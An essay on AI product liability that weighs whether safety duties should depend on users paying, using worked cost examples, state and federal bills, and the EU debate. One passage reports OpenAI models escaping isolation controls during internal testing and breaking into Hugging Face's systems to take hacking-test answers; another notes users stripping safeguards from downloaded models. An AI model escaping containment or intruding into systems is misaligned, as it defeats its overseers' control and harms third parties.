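
Suppose a provider has 1 million paying users and 10 million free users. Each user has a one-in-a-million chance per year of suffering a serious harm, and each harm costs $5 million. Safety training that costs $15 million a year would halve the risk for everyone. These figures are invented to illustrate the incentive.

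The provider should expect 11 serious harms a year without the training, ten of them to free users, and 5.5 with it. If the provider is strictly liable to all its users, the training saves it $27.5 million in compensation, so it pays for the training. If it is liable only to paying users, the training saves it $2.5 million, so it does not pay for it.

Under the narrower rule, the provider is $12.5 million better off without the training, but its users suffer an extra $27.5 million of harm. Subscribers can claim compensation, but the model they use is twice as likely to injure them as it would be if the rule covered everybody.

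| Who can claim | What the training saves the provider | What the provider does | Expected serious harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 million users | $27.5 million | Trains | 5.5 |
| Only the 1 million paying users | $2.5 million | Does not train | 11 |
| Only paying users, if the provider can also buy a $1 million filter for them | $1.25 million once the filter is in place | Buys the filter and does not train | 10.5 |

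The choice of rule affects the decision only if the training costs between $2.5 million and $27.5 million. If it costs less, the savings from subscribers' claims alone justify the training, and free users benefit as well. If it costs more, the provider doesn't train under either rule. The share of users who pay also matters, because each user who can claim adds $2.50 a year to the savings. A provider with 6 million subscribers would break even on the training from subscribers alone.

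*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar gap between private and public benefits, in which retraining a model on fresh data can be worthwhile for society even when it costs the company more than the company gains.

Developers can do more or less safety training, so a narrower duty would be more likely to shrink it than to end it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, assumes that accidents fall as a developer adds safety data, but with diminishing returns. The expected cost of accidents is proportional to 1/n^β, where n is the amount of data and β measures how easily the model learns from it. If β is 1, doubling the data halves the accidents, and the amount worth buying is proportional to the square root of the liability. A provider liable to one in eleven of its users would then buy about 30% as much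 data as one liable to all of them, and accidents would be about 3.3 times as common.

Competition can also weaken the incentive. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains that safety research is largely a fixed cost that a company pays before it sells anything, so a company with a smaller share of the market gets less back from it. If two equal rivals split the 11 million users, safety training would save each of them only $13.75 million under strict liability to everyone, and neither would do it. The rivals could share the cost of the research. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, suggests that insurers could organise this, as American car insurers did when they jointly funded a research institute on crash safety.

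### Taking a duty away or adding one

The example so far uses strict liability, but the general duty in American negligence law already extends to free users. A payment-based rule could therefore either remove that duty, as the recreational use statutes did for visitors who enter land without paying, or keep it and make the provider strictly liable to subscribers.

In theory, negligence gives the provider a stronger reason to train than strict liability does. If a court decides that reasonable care included the training, a provider that skipped it could owe $55 million for all 11 harms. It would avoid liability entirely by spending $15 million on the training. It would still train if only a third of the victims won their cases.

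In practice many victims might lose. *Law Proofing the Future* points out that the complexity of AI can make the details of any negligence too unclear to prove. A victim would also have to show that the missing training caused their injury, which is difficult if training prevents only half of such injuries. If a quarter of victims won, the provider's expected liability would be $13.75 million, and it would save money by not training.

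In that situation, a stricter duty to subscribers might help everyone. Suppose free users still had to prove negligence, and a quarter of them succeeded, while all injured subscribers received compensation automatically. Without the training, the provider would expect to pay $5 million to subscribers and $12.5 million to free users. With it, the provider would expect to pay $2.5 million to subscribers and nothing to free users. The training would now save $15 million, exactly what it costs, so a slightly higher risk or a few more subscribers would make it worthwhile, and free users would get a safer model too.

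A version that removed the duty to free users would instead reduce the provider's incentive to spend on safety training. If a quarter of subscribers proved negligence, the provider's expected liability without training would be only $1.25 million.

### A filter that only subscribers get

A provider can also protect subscribers without changing the model. Suppose it can buy an output filter, a separate program that checks each answer before the user sees it. The filter costs $1 million a year for the million paying users and halves their risk. If only those users can claim compensation, the filter saves the provider $2.5 million, so the provider buys it. Subscribers then face half the risk that free users face with the same model.

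The filter also makes training less attractive. With subscribers' risk already halved, training would save the provider only another $1.25 million. Extending the filter to free users, also at $1 each, would cost $10 million and prevent $25 million of harm, but the provider would not be liable for that harm.

A duty to all users would not guarantee training either. Strict liability to everyone would lead this provider to filter everybody's answers for $11 million, because that is cheaper than the training and prevents just as much harm. Adding the training would save only another $13.75 million, less than its $15 million cost. The wider duty makes the provider look for the cheapest way to protect all its users, which will only sometimes be training.

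Giving only subscribers a safety filter would be riskier for a provider that still owed free users reasonable care. An injured free user could cite the filter as evidence that the precaution was available and effective, and that the provider had considered the danger. This gives the provider a reason to extend a cheap filter to everyone, though it might also make its lawyers wary of introducing one for subscribers.

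### Prices, advertising and people who would pay for safety

Without training or a filter, each subscriber in the example costs the provider an average of $5 a year in compensation, which the provider would normally add to the price. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* describes consumers as in effect buying a liability insurance policy bundled with the product. For someone who pays $20 a month, an extra 42 cents a month would hardly matter.

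A duty tied to payment could give providers a reason to steer customers from cheap plans to free ones. Suppose a provider earns $96 a year from a customer on an $8-a-month plan and could earn $93 by showing the same person advertisements on a free plan. If the law makes the provider liable only to subscribers, and it expects to pay $5 a year in compensation per subscriber, the subscription is worth $91. The provider would then earn more if the customer moved to the free plan, where they would face the same risk but have no claim. A provider would not give up the fee from a $200 plan to avoid $5 of liability, so any shift would mostly affect people on low-priced plans. A rule that counted advertising as payment, as EU product liability law in effect does, would remove this incentive.

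But some users would pay more for a safer model, which gives the provider a reason to spend on safety training. Polinsky and Shavell note that Volvo can charge more for its cars because of their safety record. Cirrus Design became the bestselling maker of four-seat, single-engine planes partly because it fitted a parachute that lowers the whole aircraft to the ground if the pilot loses control. If a provider's million subscribers would each pay $15 a year more for a safer model, that would cover the cost of the training, and free users would benefit too.

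That is a lot to pay for a very small reduction in risk. Halving a one-in-a-million chance of a $5 million loss is worth $2.50 a year to a subscriber who considers only the expected loss. Parents choosing a chatbot for a child might pay far more. But the provider could also earn that money by selling the filter as a premium feature, which would cost it less and would not change the service for free users.

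Users would also have to know which model was safer. Shavell shows that when buyers can judge the risk of each product, companies take the right amount of care even without liability, because a dangerous product has to be cheaper to attract customers. If buyers know only the average risk across all companies, a company can't charge more for a safer product, so none spends more on safety. Chatbots seem closer to the second case, because users can't tell from a few months of conversation whether a model has a one-in-a-million fault or a two-in-a-million fault.

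Past scandals can give a rough idea of how customers react to reports of danger. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% after seven people died from contaminated capsules in 1982, and Audi's American sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated without warning. A US government study later blamed the drivers, so a company can lose customers over a defect that may not exist. Polinsky and Shavell think customers react much less to harms that are rare or hard to trace to the product. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot may make the news, but people may never connect a wrong dose of medicine to the chatbot that suggested it.

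Free users also have some of this influence, because the company loses advertising revenue when they leave. Third parties have almost none. For example, Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after his conversations with ChatGPT, could not have protected herself by choosing a safer chatbot.

Trout concludes from the economic literature that liability does less to encourage care when the victims are customers, since the market already gives companies some reason to protect them. This is a serious problem for a payment-based rule, because a duty limited to paying users would make companies liable to the people whose spending already gives them some influence and do nothing for people who have less.

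### Providers that cannot pay

Liability also has less effect on a company that couldn't afford to pay a claim. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets, who will treat an accident that makes them liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes them liable for $30,000. They would lose $30,000 either way, so they take too little care and do too much of the risky activity.

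Suppose a start-up also has a million paying users and the same risks, but only $2 million in assets, so one serious harm would bankrupt it. The chance of at least one in a year is about 63%, and the $1 million filter would reduce it to about 39%. Under strict liability, the filter would cut a richer company's expected losses by $2.5 million, but it would cut the start-up's by only about $480,000, so the start-up does not buy it.

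The start-up might take more care under negligence. If a court would treat the filter as reasonable care, buying it would remove a 63% chance of losing $2 million, an expected loss of nearly $1.3 million. Shavell shows that this is true more generally, because careful companies escape liability completely under negligence, whereas under strict liability care only makes a payment less likely. Making a small provider strictly liable to its subscribers could therefore lead it to take less care, if strict liability replaced negligence instead of adding to it.

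According to Trout, researchers have found strong evidence of this problem in industries that cause environmental harm. In 1990 the economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found that large firms preferred to buy from small firms with few assets when the inputs were hazardous to make. A payment-based rule could encourage the same arrangement in AI. A wealthy developer could give its model away and let a small company charge for access. The developer would have no duty because it had not charged, and the small company could not afford to honour its duty.

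The usual remedy is to require companies to hold insurance or a minimum amount of money. If an insurer can see how careful a company is, it can charge careless companies more, so carelessness costs them money before anyone is hurt. Shavell (2005) points out that a minimum asset rule can also keep out people with too little money to qualify. For AI, this might include small developers whose products would have been worth the risk.

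Even a rich provider may have little to lose when a user's loss is purely financial. Where courts enforce the liability caps in OpenAI's consumer terms, claims from free users and $20-a-month subscribers are too small to give the company much reason to stop its chatbot from giving wrong tax deadlines.

At the other extreme, a catastrophe could cost more than any company owns. A 1957 law caps the liability of American nuclear power companies for accidents at the most insurance the industry can buy. Kierans and colleagues observe that the cap limits what victims can recover but not how much damage an accident can do. The number of subscribers has little bearing on this kind of risk, because most of the victims would not be subscribers.

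Users can also undo the safeguards in a model they have downloaded, so a duty to do safety training improves safety less for downloadable models than for hosted ones.

### Do safeguards already vary by price?

If providers already gave paying users more protection, a payment-based rule might just confirm existing practice. The clearest recent evidence concerns dangerous capabilities, where safeguards depend on who the user is.

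In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model at the same price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Fable comes with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect risky requests, such as questions about breaking into a computer system. When they flag a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos has some of these safeguards switched off, and at launch only approved organisations could use it, mainly ones that defend computer systems or run important infrastructure.

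A customer could not get Mythos just by paying more. Anthropic kept the same division when it released version 5.1 of both models in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI similarly reserves unrestricted access to its hacking-capable models for vetted researchers, government partners and companies.

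Price did affect who could use the new model. For the first two weeks, Anthropic included Fable 5 in its Pro, Max, Team and some Enterprise plans, but not in its free plan, and it planned to charge subscribers extra after that. Free users therefore had a different model with its own safety training, and Anthropic's announcement does not suggest that that model's safeguards were weaker. A less capable model might be safer in some ways, since it would be less useful to a hacker, and more dangerous in others, such as giving medical advice. The worked example assumes that everyone faces the same risk, which may not be true when subscribers get a better model.

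Axios also mentions new enterprise safeguards that came with version 5.1, so some protections seem aimed at business customers. That fits the incentives in the example, because a large business can negotiate for protection and switch to another provider.

Anthropic's classifiers are limited evidence about a payment-based duty because they mostly protect other people from the user. For example, they help protect a hospital from a hacker who might steal its records, and the danger is the same whichever subscription plan the hacker has. A duty owed to subscribers would instead concern safeguards such as how the model responds to a suicidal customer. The classifiers also block some harmless requests, which Anthropic admits will frustrate people. Customers who pay the most may well want fewer safeguards, so market pressure from subscribers will not always make a model safer.

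### Liability and safety in practice

The evidence that liability makes products safer is weaker than the theory suggests. Polinsky and Shavell argue that studies have not found a significant improvement in safety from product liability, particularly for widely sold products, where customers and regulators already pressure companies. They also estimate that getting a dollar to a victim costs, on average, more than a dollar in legal expenses. They accept that liability may be worthwhile where other pressures are weak. The law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky strongly disagreed, and Polinsky and Shavell defended their position in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*.

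Chatbots are only partly the kind of product that needs little liability. They are widely used and journalists report on the worst cases, but many of the harms are hard to trace, and a person in a mental health crisis is badly placed to compare providers. Liability may therefore do more for chatbots than it did for the products in those studies, although nobody has measured the effect. Trout also cites 1993 research by Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, which found that more liability sometimes increases companies' incentive to innovate and sometimes reduces it. A very heavy duty could therefore discourage innovation, including work on new safety methods.

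Economic work on AI itself is mostly theoretical. Tsoy models a provider that supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use its chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses money but the provider doesn't. The provider still has a reason to invest in safety, because the agencies will pay more for a safer model. But each agency bargains separately, so the provider gets only part of the benefit of its safety training and may invest less than would be best for the whole industry.

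In Tsoy's model, the provider invests more in safety when businesses pay a flat subscription on top of the cost of running the AI than when it adds a margin to every token. A margin makes each use more expensive, so businesses use the AI less and the provider earns less from making it safer. In the model, fines for accidents increase safety spending, but they also reduce profits, which could slow adoption.

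Making the provider liable for accidents gives similar results in Tsoy's framework, since the parties can account for the liability when they negotiate the fee. If that is right, a payment-based duty might change little between a provider and its business customers, who can bargain over the cost of safety whoever is liable. Tsoy's framework does not include free users. They pay no fee that could rise when the AI model becomes safer, so who is legally liable is likely to matter more for them. The framework also leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that the competing businesses are alike.

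These calculations all assume that courts would apply a payment-based rule exactly as written, but juries may not. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) uses an experiment with mock jurors to test whether people adjust the blame they assign when a small change would decide who gets compensation. It cites earlier work by Best and Donohue on states where victims get nothing if they were mostly to blame for their injuries. Juries in those states were less likely than juries in states without that cut-off to assign victims more than half the blame, though the states may differ in other ways.

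A rule that fully compensated subscribers but gave free users nothing would create an even sharper cut-off. If a jury had to decide whether a user had paid, jurors who sympathised with an injured free user might count personal data or looking at advertisements as payment. A provider that expected this would have to allow for some claims from free users, and so have more reason to train than the $2.5 million in the example suggests.

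## Should paid access carry the stronger duty, or should the line fall elsewhere?

A rule that protected only paying users would probably weaken safety training, but some people might still think it fair. Most of the arguments for it are reasonable but tend to support a different rule, such as one that depends on whether the supplier is in business or still controls the model. American lawmakers and campaigners have drafted several AI liability bills since 2025, and the four discussed below give free users the same claims as paying ones.

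### Arguments for a payment-based rule

One argument for a stronger duty on paid access is that a company charging $20 a month profits from exposing its customers to the risk that its chatbot will injure them. A student who posts a small model online for free makes no such profit, and most people would hesitate to bankrupt the student over a bad answer. But fees are a poor measure of profit. OpenAI earns money from free users through advertisements, and Meta can benefit from a free model if developers get used to building on it, while a volunteer group that charges €3 a month to cover the cost of its computers makes no profit. The EU's test of commercial activity fits this argument better than payment does, because it covers ChatGPT's free plan and normally leaves out the student.

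Another argument is that a company that charges can spread the cost of injuries among its customers, while one with no customers can't. In a 1944 California case, a bottle of Coca-Cola exploded in the hand of a waitress, Gladys Escola. Justice Roger Traynor argued in a separate opinion that the manufacturer should pay even if it had been careful, because it could insure against such injuries and the cost would be "distributed among the public as a cost of doing business".

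But Escola hadn't bought the bottle she was putting in the restaurant's fridge. The company could afford to compensate her because of its customers' money, but that has no bearing on whether she should be compensated.

The argument is harder to answer when there is little revenue to cover the cost. OpenAI's advertising brings in about $1 billion a year, which is less than a dollar for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. If strict liability to free users cost more than that, subscribers would have to cover the difference or OpenAI would have to shrink the free plan. There are no good public figures on what the injuries would cost. This is a reason to be cautious about strict liability to free users, but not to drop the ordinary duty of care, which costs a careful provider much less.

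Subscription income doesn't guarantee compensation either. Character.AI, whose premium plan Sewell Setzer paid for, has filed for bankruptcy, as Kahn (2026) noted in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*.

People who pay may also rely on a model more. Someone who spends $200 a month probably uses it for more serious work than someone on a free plan, and may have given up other sources of advice. Courts can already take that into account without a special rule, because a claim over careless financial information requires justifiable reliance, whoever paid. And a free user who can't afford a lawyer or a therapist may depend on a chatbot more than a law firm depends on its enterprise plan, since the firm has staff who can check the answers. Free users are probably poorer on average, so a payment-based rule would give the least protection to the people who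 can least afford a loss.

Users mostly don't know how much risk they accept when they choose a cheaper product with less protection. This weakens the argument that the rule is justified because people should be free to make that choice. The argument also doesn't justify the rule for people who made no choice.

A payment-based rule would not have covered a break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026, because it did not come from a customer's use of a paid product. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking abilities internally, with some safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Nobody had told them to target it, and they seem to have taken only the answers to a hacking test. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI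 Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

The best argument for a lighter duty when a model is supplied free is that scientists can study a downloaded model in ways they can't study a hosted one, and small companies can build on it cheaply. Kahn's article warns that strict liability could curtail open-source development. This is plausible because a developer that earns nothing from a model has little reason to accept even a small risk of a large claim.

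A free chatbot with private weights does not deserve the same allowance, since outsiders can't freely inspect it or build on it. It can also hurt more people than a paid one because more people use it. Even for open-weight models, the case for the allowance weakens as they become more capable. If a closed model needs strong safeguards against helping hackers, so does an open-weight model of similar ability, which its developer can't recall.

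Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned of "a coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from powerful open-source models. Altman's company competes with those models, but his warning could still be right. If free releases carried a lighter duty, the most capable models could be excluded from it. That would have a drawback, because safety researchers often want to study the strongest models.

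### Five other places to draw the line

A legislature could base the stronger duty on control over the running model, capability, number of users, revenue or a company's role in the supply chain. The table applies each criterion to three suppliers. One is a large AI company with a free chatbot. Another is a ten-person start-up that charges 50,000 people $10 a month for a tutoring app, which it built on someone else's model and runs on rented computers. The third is a small research institute that gives away the weights of a modest model it trained.

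| What triggers the stronger duty | Large company's free chatbot | Start-up's paid app | Institute's free weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment by the user | No | Yes | No |
| Control over the running model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training with more than 10²⁶ operations | Yes, if its model is that large | No | No |
| More than 10,000 users | Yes | Yes | Unclear, because nobody can count the users of downloaded copies |
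| Revenue above $500 million a year | Yes | No | No |
| Having developed the model | Yes | No, unless it alters the model substantially | Yes |

Payment is the only trigger in the table that imposes the stronger duty on the start-up but not on the large company. That is a strange result for a rule whose supporters want those who profit to pay.

### Control

A provider that hosts a model can still correct it, so it makes sense to require more of that provider, as the EU's Product Liability Directive already does.

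The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive also used control, but more narrowly. The European Commission published it in 2022 to help people prove negligence. In some circumstances, a court could have presumed that the defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did. Regardless of payment, this presumption would have applied to someone who used the system for private purposes only if they had materially interfered with how it operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to do so.

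OpenAI takes a similar approach to cybersecurity. It wants governments to require developers, model hosts, application providers, and users to each secure the systems they control.

A rule based on control would benefit users of hosted chatbots, whether or not they pay, and developers of open-weight models, who would escape most of the burden. It would disadvantage people hurt by a downloaded copy, especially if whoever ran it has no money. A developer could also cut its liability by publishing a model's weights instead of hosting it, which is a bad incentive because nobody can undo a release.

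The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* closes much of that gap. The institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, wrote it as a model bill, so it has no legal force unless a state adopts it. Under the bill, developers that release weights count as manufacturers if the weights enabled the deployment that caused the harm. A developer can avoid liability by proving that someone else substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. But this defense fails if the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable" the alteration.

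That exception could leave developers with very little protection. By the day after Amazon released Ergo, people had posted copies without its safeguards, so a developer would struggle to argue that such changes were unforeseeable. If the bill covered Ergo, Amazon might have to pay for harm that happened only because a stranger had removed the model's safety training. Injured people would gain a defendant with money, but fewer companies would want to publish weights.

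The bill would also void any licence term that requires a model's users to cover its developer's liability under the Act. The Llama licences include such a term.

### Capability and computing power

The model bill defines a frontier developer as anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold each state can adjust, or who develops, maintains or controls a "frontier AI model". A frontier AI model is one that can perform at least two kinds of mental task, such as language and planning, and could cause death, serious injury, severe psychological harm or major disruption to infrastructure if it operated without meaningful human control.

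Ordinary chatbots might meet that description, given what families allege in the lawsuits over suicides. A court might also class the Lyon institute's model, which misplaced a decimal point in a dose of medicine, as frontier, even though the institute used only a hundredth of the compute threshold. The bill's findings refer to "a small number of developers", so its definitions seem broader than its purpose.

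Computing power is much easier to measure than capability, and a company knows how much it has used before it releases a model. A rule based on compute would spare hobbyists, universities and most start-ups. It would help protect people from catastrophic misuse of the largest models but leave out those harmed in everyday ways by smaller ones, since a model trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations can still give someone the wrong drug dose.

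Porcaro would go further and treat advanced AI as ultrahazardous, arguing that it creates some risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. American courts use that category for activities such as blasting with explosives. Anyone who carries on such an activity must pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were and whether or not they charged anyone.

When courts decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, one factor they consider is whether it is in common use, and more than a billion people talk to chatbots. The label fits OpenAI's test of hacking agents much better than it fits a student asking for help with an essay, so it would be little help to most of the people now suing over chatbots.

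### Users and revenue

Two almost identical state bills from February 2026 show how a size-based threshold works. Delegate Grammer introduced the Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 712* (2026), which went to the Judiciary Committee. Three days later, Senator Rachel Ventura introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), SB 3502. Neither appears to have become law.

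Both bills would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and false assurances about safety. A deployer, meaning someone who operates an AI system for themselves or others, would be liable in a developer's place if they substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. Price doesn't matter under either bill. Both also cover financial and emotional harm, so the bakery owner who paid a tax penalty because of a chatbot's mistake might have a claim even on a free plan, if careless design caused the mistake.

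In Illinois and Maryland, a business does not count as a deployer if it has fewer than 20 employees or fewer than 10,000 users. Because a business only has to be under one of these limits, a companion app with 15 employees and five million teenage users would be exempt. In Illinois, so would a company with 5,000 employees and 9,000 users, though Maryland limits the exemption to individuals and small businesses. To exempt only operators whose mistakes could hurt few people, a legislature would look just at the number of users or require a business to be under both limits.

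The exemption does not cover small developers. A student who trains a model alone and gives it away would have the same duties as Google. Someone who uses an open-source system without substantially modifying it is not a developer, and systems used only for peer-reviewed research are exempt. The exemption therefore benefits small businesses that build on other people's models and disadvantages their customers, who would have to rely on existing law.

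The Illinois text joins the three grounds of liability with "and", so read literally, it would require an injured person to prove all three: careless design, careless warnings and a broken promise. This is probably a drafting slip, since almost nobody could win such a case.

Maryland's bill has a more promising idea. Courts would presume a product was not defective if its developer had documented its testing in line with the industry's best practices, reduced foreseeable risks as far as possible and told users about them. An injured person could still rebut the presumption. This approach would reward safety work directly, whether the model was free or cost $200 a month. The danger is that a company could produce good paperwork despite poor safety training.

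California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, bases developers' duties on both compute and revenue. Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish information about a new model before release and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates, must also write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties against developers under the law, so the law doesn't give an injured person a claim for compensation.

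SB 53 counts revenue from any source, so a company as large as Meta doesn't avoid the extra duties by giving a model away. That makes total revenue a much better test than whether a particular user paid, and it is also a fair guide to whether a company can afford to comply. But a lab that had raised billions from investors and sold almost nothing would stay under the threshold, even if its model was as dangerous as OpenAI's. The law has been in force since January 2026, and OpenAI asked the state to strengthen it in August, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

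### Role in the supply chain

The AI LEAD Act is the most developed federal proposal that assigns liability by role. Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. Senate as *S. 2937* in September 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee. Their summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system for their own use or others'.

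Under the bill, a developer would be liable for carelessness, and strictly liable if the system was unreasonably dangerous "at the time of sale or distribution". Giving a model away is distribution, so free users and bystanders could claim, and the bill expressly allows claims by people who bought nothing from the developer. Companies could not use their terms to waive users' rights or limit liability unreasonably, which would probably end the $100 caps for injuries. Someone challenging a system's design would normally still have to show that a reasonable alternative existed, so the strict liability is closer to negligence than it sounds.

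The AI LEAD Act is hard on people who aren't in business. Under existing product liability law, a student who releases a free model would usually escape strict liability because the student is a noncommercial supplier, but the bill treats the student like any other developer. Its definition of an AI system covers almost any software that makes predictions or recommendations, so it could include a free chess program. The Maryland and Illinois bills at least require some carelessness before imposing liability.

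Deployers would usually be better off. A court would have to dismiss a deployer from a case if the developer was taking part and could pay, unless the deployer had substantially modified or deliberately misused the system. But if the court could not reach the developer, or the developer was insolvent, the deployer could owe everything the developer would have owed. The Ohio start-up that hosted Kimi K3 could therefore have to pay for a fault in Moonshot's weights if the court could not reach Moonshot in China. Foreign developers would have to appoint a US agent to accept legal papers, which would reduce this risk.

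Injured people would benefit most from this arrangement, because they would usually have somebody to sue. Large developers would lose, and might respond by competing with their own customers, which Kahn mentions as a possible effect of strict liability. A developer that has to pay for faults in every tutoring app built on its model may prefer to run the only such app itself.

### The European Parliament divides

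The Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive in 2025, and members of the European Parliament argued about it again on 22 October 2026. Stanciuc reported that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that covers the testing and development of AI, and compared AI companies to the maker of an exploding phone charger.

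Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook and accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a different planet. The split did not quite follow party lines, as the German conservative Axel Voss called for an international inspection regime with mandatory testing and liability requirements (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

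Commissioner Jozef Síkela told the Parliament that the Commission had supported the directive but met "a big reluctance" from national governments. He added that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, told Tech Policy Press that fines under that Act can punish a company without compensating anyone, and that people would still struggle to prove fault and causation.

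The phone charger comparison is a little out of date, because the new Product Liability Directive also covers commercial software. But the gap van Sparrentak wants to fill is real. The directive compensates only individuals, not companies, and doesn't hold manufacturers liable for products they never put on the market, so it would not have helped Hugging Face. A rule for harm during testing can't depend on payment, since companies often test a model before anyone can buy it.

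Reviving the directive would help injured people who have to prove negligence, including those hurt by free models supplied outside the course of business. Developers and businesses that use AI would face more claims. Its supporters will struggle to pass it, though, unless national governments have changed their minds.

### What American politicians and AI companies want

In the United States, the break-in at Hugging Face moved the debate towards agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Hawley called for new AI regulation, a stance that Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described as at odds with much of the Republican Party and the White House. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that he was still arguing for AI developers to face product-liability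 standards, a year after proposing the AI LEAD Act.

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, then introduced a narrower bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). The bill draws the line by role and type of harm, so it would help companies that are hacked but not someone who got bad medical advice from a chatbot.

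Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI wants mandatory rules based on capability, including tests before release and incident reports. Citing Politico, Stanciuc adds that Altman has suggested his own liability scheme for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks without human help. OpenAI also supports compulsory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

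These positions would put heavier duties on OpenAI, but they would also burden its closest rivals, including companies that give away models of similar ability. They would do less about the suicides and delusions at issue in most of the lawsuits against OpenAI. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that Anthropic regards liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question. None of the companies' reported proposals distinguishes between free and paid access.

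In September, Senate leaders were discussing a federal "duty of care" that differs from the duty in negligence because developers would answer to the government. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their models. Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable. On the reported terms, neither subscribers nor free users would gain a claim for compensation. The proposal is unlikely to pass because President Trump has said that existing powers are adequate.

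The talks could still affect injured people, because the negotiators were also considering whether to bar states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. In June, a House draft proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). But in October, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

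Most American negligence law is state law, so much depends on how broadly Congress words any law overriding it. The AI LEAD Act would let states keep stronger protections. If Congress instead blocked negligence claims against AI developers and put nothing in their place, free users would lose their main route to compensation. Subscribers would lose it too, but they could still sue for breach of contract, so payment would matter more than it does now.
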